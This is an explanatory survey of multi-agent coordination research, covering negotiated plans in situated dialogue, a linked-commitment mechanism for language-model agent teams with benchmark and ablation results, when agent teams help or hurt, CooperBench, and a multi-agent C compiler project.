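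Brenner and Kruijff-Korbayová, in *A Continual Multiagent Planning Approach to Situated Dialogue*, give the example of Bill, who wants pizza. He needs his oven to bake it and a robot to bring it to him, but he can only talk to them at home. The planner automatically puts a negotiation step before any action by an agent that hasn't agreed to it:

1. Bill goes home.
2. He asks the oven to bake the pizza. The oven agrees, bakes it and tells him when it is done.
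3. He asks the robot to bring him the pizza. The robot agrees and does so.
4. Bill eats the pizza.

Bill has to start carrying out his plan before he can discuss it with anyone, so these agents could not have agreed on everything in advance.

An agent that receives a request translates it into a goal and looks for a plan to achieve it. If it finds one, it adopts the goal as a temporary subgoal, which it must achieve at some point but need not preserve afterwards. Bill requests only the last action in a partner's part of the plan and leaves the rest to the partner. The partner may then find that it needs help itself, as MrChips did when it had to fetch coffee. In a simulation of a similar errand, the agents called the planner 13 times, which took less than half a second in total.

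The agents avoid negotiating about steps that may never matter, and don't have to plan their partners' work in detail. But they must be able to communicate whenever they need help, and they may start something that their partners won't finish. For example, if the oven is broken, Bill has gone home for nothing. Brenner and Kruijff-Korbayová left harder cases to future work, including refusals, conflicting goals and failed actions.

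### Linked commitments among language-model agents

When a request sets off a chain of further requests, it may be unclear who has to fix a problem at the far end. *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for teams of language-model agents by attaching duties to both sides of every delegation. The agent that accepts a task has to do it and report anything that affects it. The agent that delegated the task has to keep monitoring it, check the result and intervene if necessary. Jennings's conventions mainly govern what an agent does when its own commitment changes, whereas this mechanism also gives the delegating agent a continuing duty.

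A commitment begins as a request, which doesn't oblige the other agent to do anything. Once the two agents have agreed on the result, the deadline and the resources, work can start, and neither can change those terms without the other's consent. The commitment ends when the delegating agent has verified the result, or when either agent terminates it under the agreed terms.

Suppose one agent has promised a customer a price quote. It asks a second agent for the production cost, and the second asks a third for an exchange rate. If the third agent's currency tool fails, the third agent tells the second, which closes that commitment and finds a replacement. The first agent is still responsible for the quote but hears about the problem only if it affects the production cost, so no agent needs to see the whole chain.

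Nguyen and colleagues compared the mechanism with ten others, including teams with fixed roles, teams that debate and teams that broadcast everything. The most relevant tests were Claw-Eval, whose tasks involve several online services and deliberate failures, and Claw-Eval-Live, which uses changing real-world workflows. They divided the tools at random so that no agent could complete a task alone:

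| Benchmark | Language model | Linked commitments | Best of the other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claw-Eval | Qwen3-4B | 63.0 | 44.3 |
| Claw-Eval | GPT-5.4 | 72.8 | 66.5 |
| Claw-Eval-Live | Qwen3-4B | 61.4 | 59.5 |
| Claw-Eval-Live | GPT-5.4 | 79.4 | 71.9 |

The agents with linked commitments were also better at recovering from failures. With GPT-5.4, they changed course after 99% of tool failures on Claw-Eval, and 67% of those changes solved the problem or got round it. Multiplying the two rates gives a recovery rate of about 66%, compared with about 46% for AutoGen, the next best method. GPTSwarm's agents reacted to 95% of failures but recovered from only 31%.

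Nguyen and colleagues then removed parts of the mechanism one at a time:

| Version, with GPT-5.4 on Claw-Eval | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.8 |
| Only the most relevant agent receives the task at first | 61.5 |
| No explicit duties for the delegating agent | 60.4 |
| No explicit duties for the agent that accepts the task | 50.4 |
| No message protocol | 46.7 |

Both sets of duties matter, but the lead on this benchmark also depends on giving every agent the task at the start, as the complete version does. When only one agent received it, the score fell below the 66.5 of AgentVerse, the best competing method.

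The researchers also looked at when agents recognised that they needed to delegate. This happened before execution in 39.6% of the Claw-Eval runs they examined, during execution in 44.0%, and at both times in 16.5%. In about 60% of the runs, a complete division of the work in advance would have had to anticipate needs that the agents discovered only while working. With linked commitments, no central coordinator has to anticipate these needs, but each delegating agent has to spend some time supervising, and pairs of agents that communicated did so between four and five times on average.

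### Dividing tasks and dividing software

Dividing work among language-model agents helps on some tasks and hurts on others. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (December 2025), Kim, Gu and colleagues compared single agents with several kinds of team, giving all of them the same tools and computing budgets. On financial analysis, which splits into largely separate parts, a team with a central coordinator did about 81% better than a single agent. On web browsing, where agents can't know beforehand what they will find, a coordinated team did barely better than a single agent, while a team whose agents talked directly to each other did about 9% better. On tasks where each step depended on the one before it, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%.

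Software is a difficult case because two features that look separate may require changes to the same lines of code. This problem doesn't show up in short programming exercises such as HumanEval, where one agent can write each function alone. GPT-5.4 scored between 87.9% and 98.5% on HumanEval across the eleven methods that Nguyen and colleagues compared.

*CooperBench*, released by Khatua, Zhu and colleagues in January 2026, tests the harder case. It has more than 600 tasks, most of which involve adding two features to the same existing program. Either one agent writes both features, or two agents write one each and exchange messages as they work. Pairs succeeded about 30% less often on average than single agents. Their messages were often vague, badly timed or wrong. Agents also broke promises and held mistaken beliefs about what their partners were doing, much like the household agents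 in *Observe, Share, or Predict?*. Assigning each agent a feature did not settle how the two pieces of code would fit together.

Agents can also coordinate through shared files. In early 2026, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had 16 Claude agents write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions, with no agent in charge. To claim a task, an agent added a file to a shared folder, and if two agents claimed the same task, the version-control system made the second choose another. This worked well while many separate tests were failing, because each agent could work on a different one.

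Compiling the Linux kernel was one large task, so the agents all ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. Carlini solved this by having an established compiler handle most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, so that each agent looked for bugs in a different set of remaining files. This was a single project with no comparison group, so it doesn't show how much time the shared folder saved. But the agents could claim tasks without messaging each other only as long as somebody had already divided the work.
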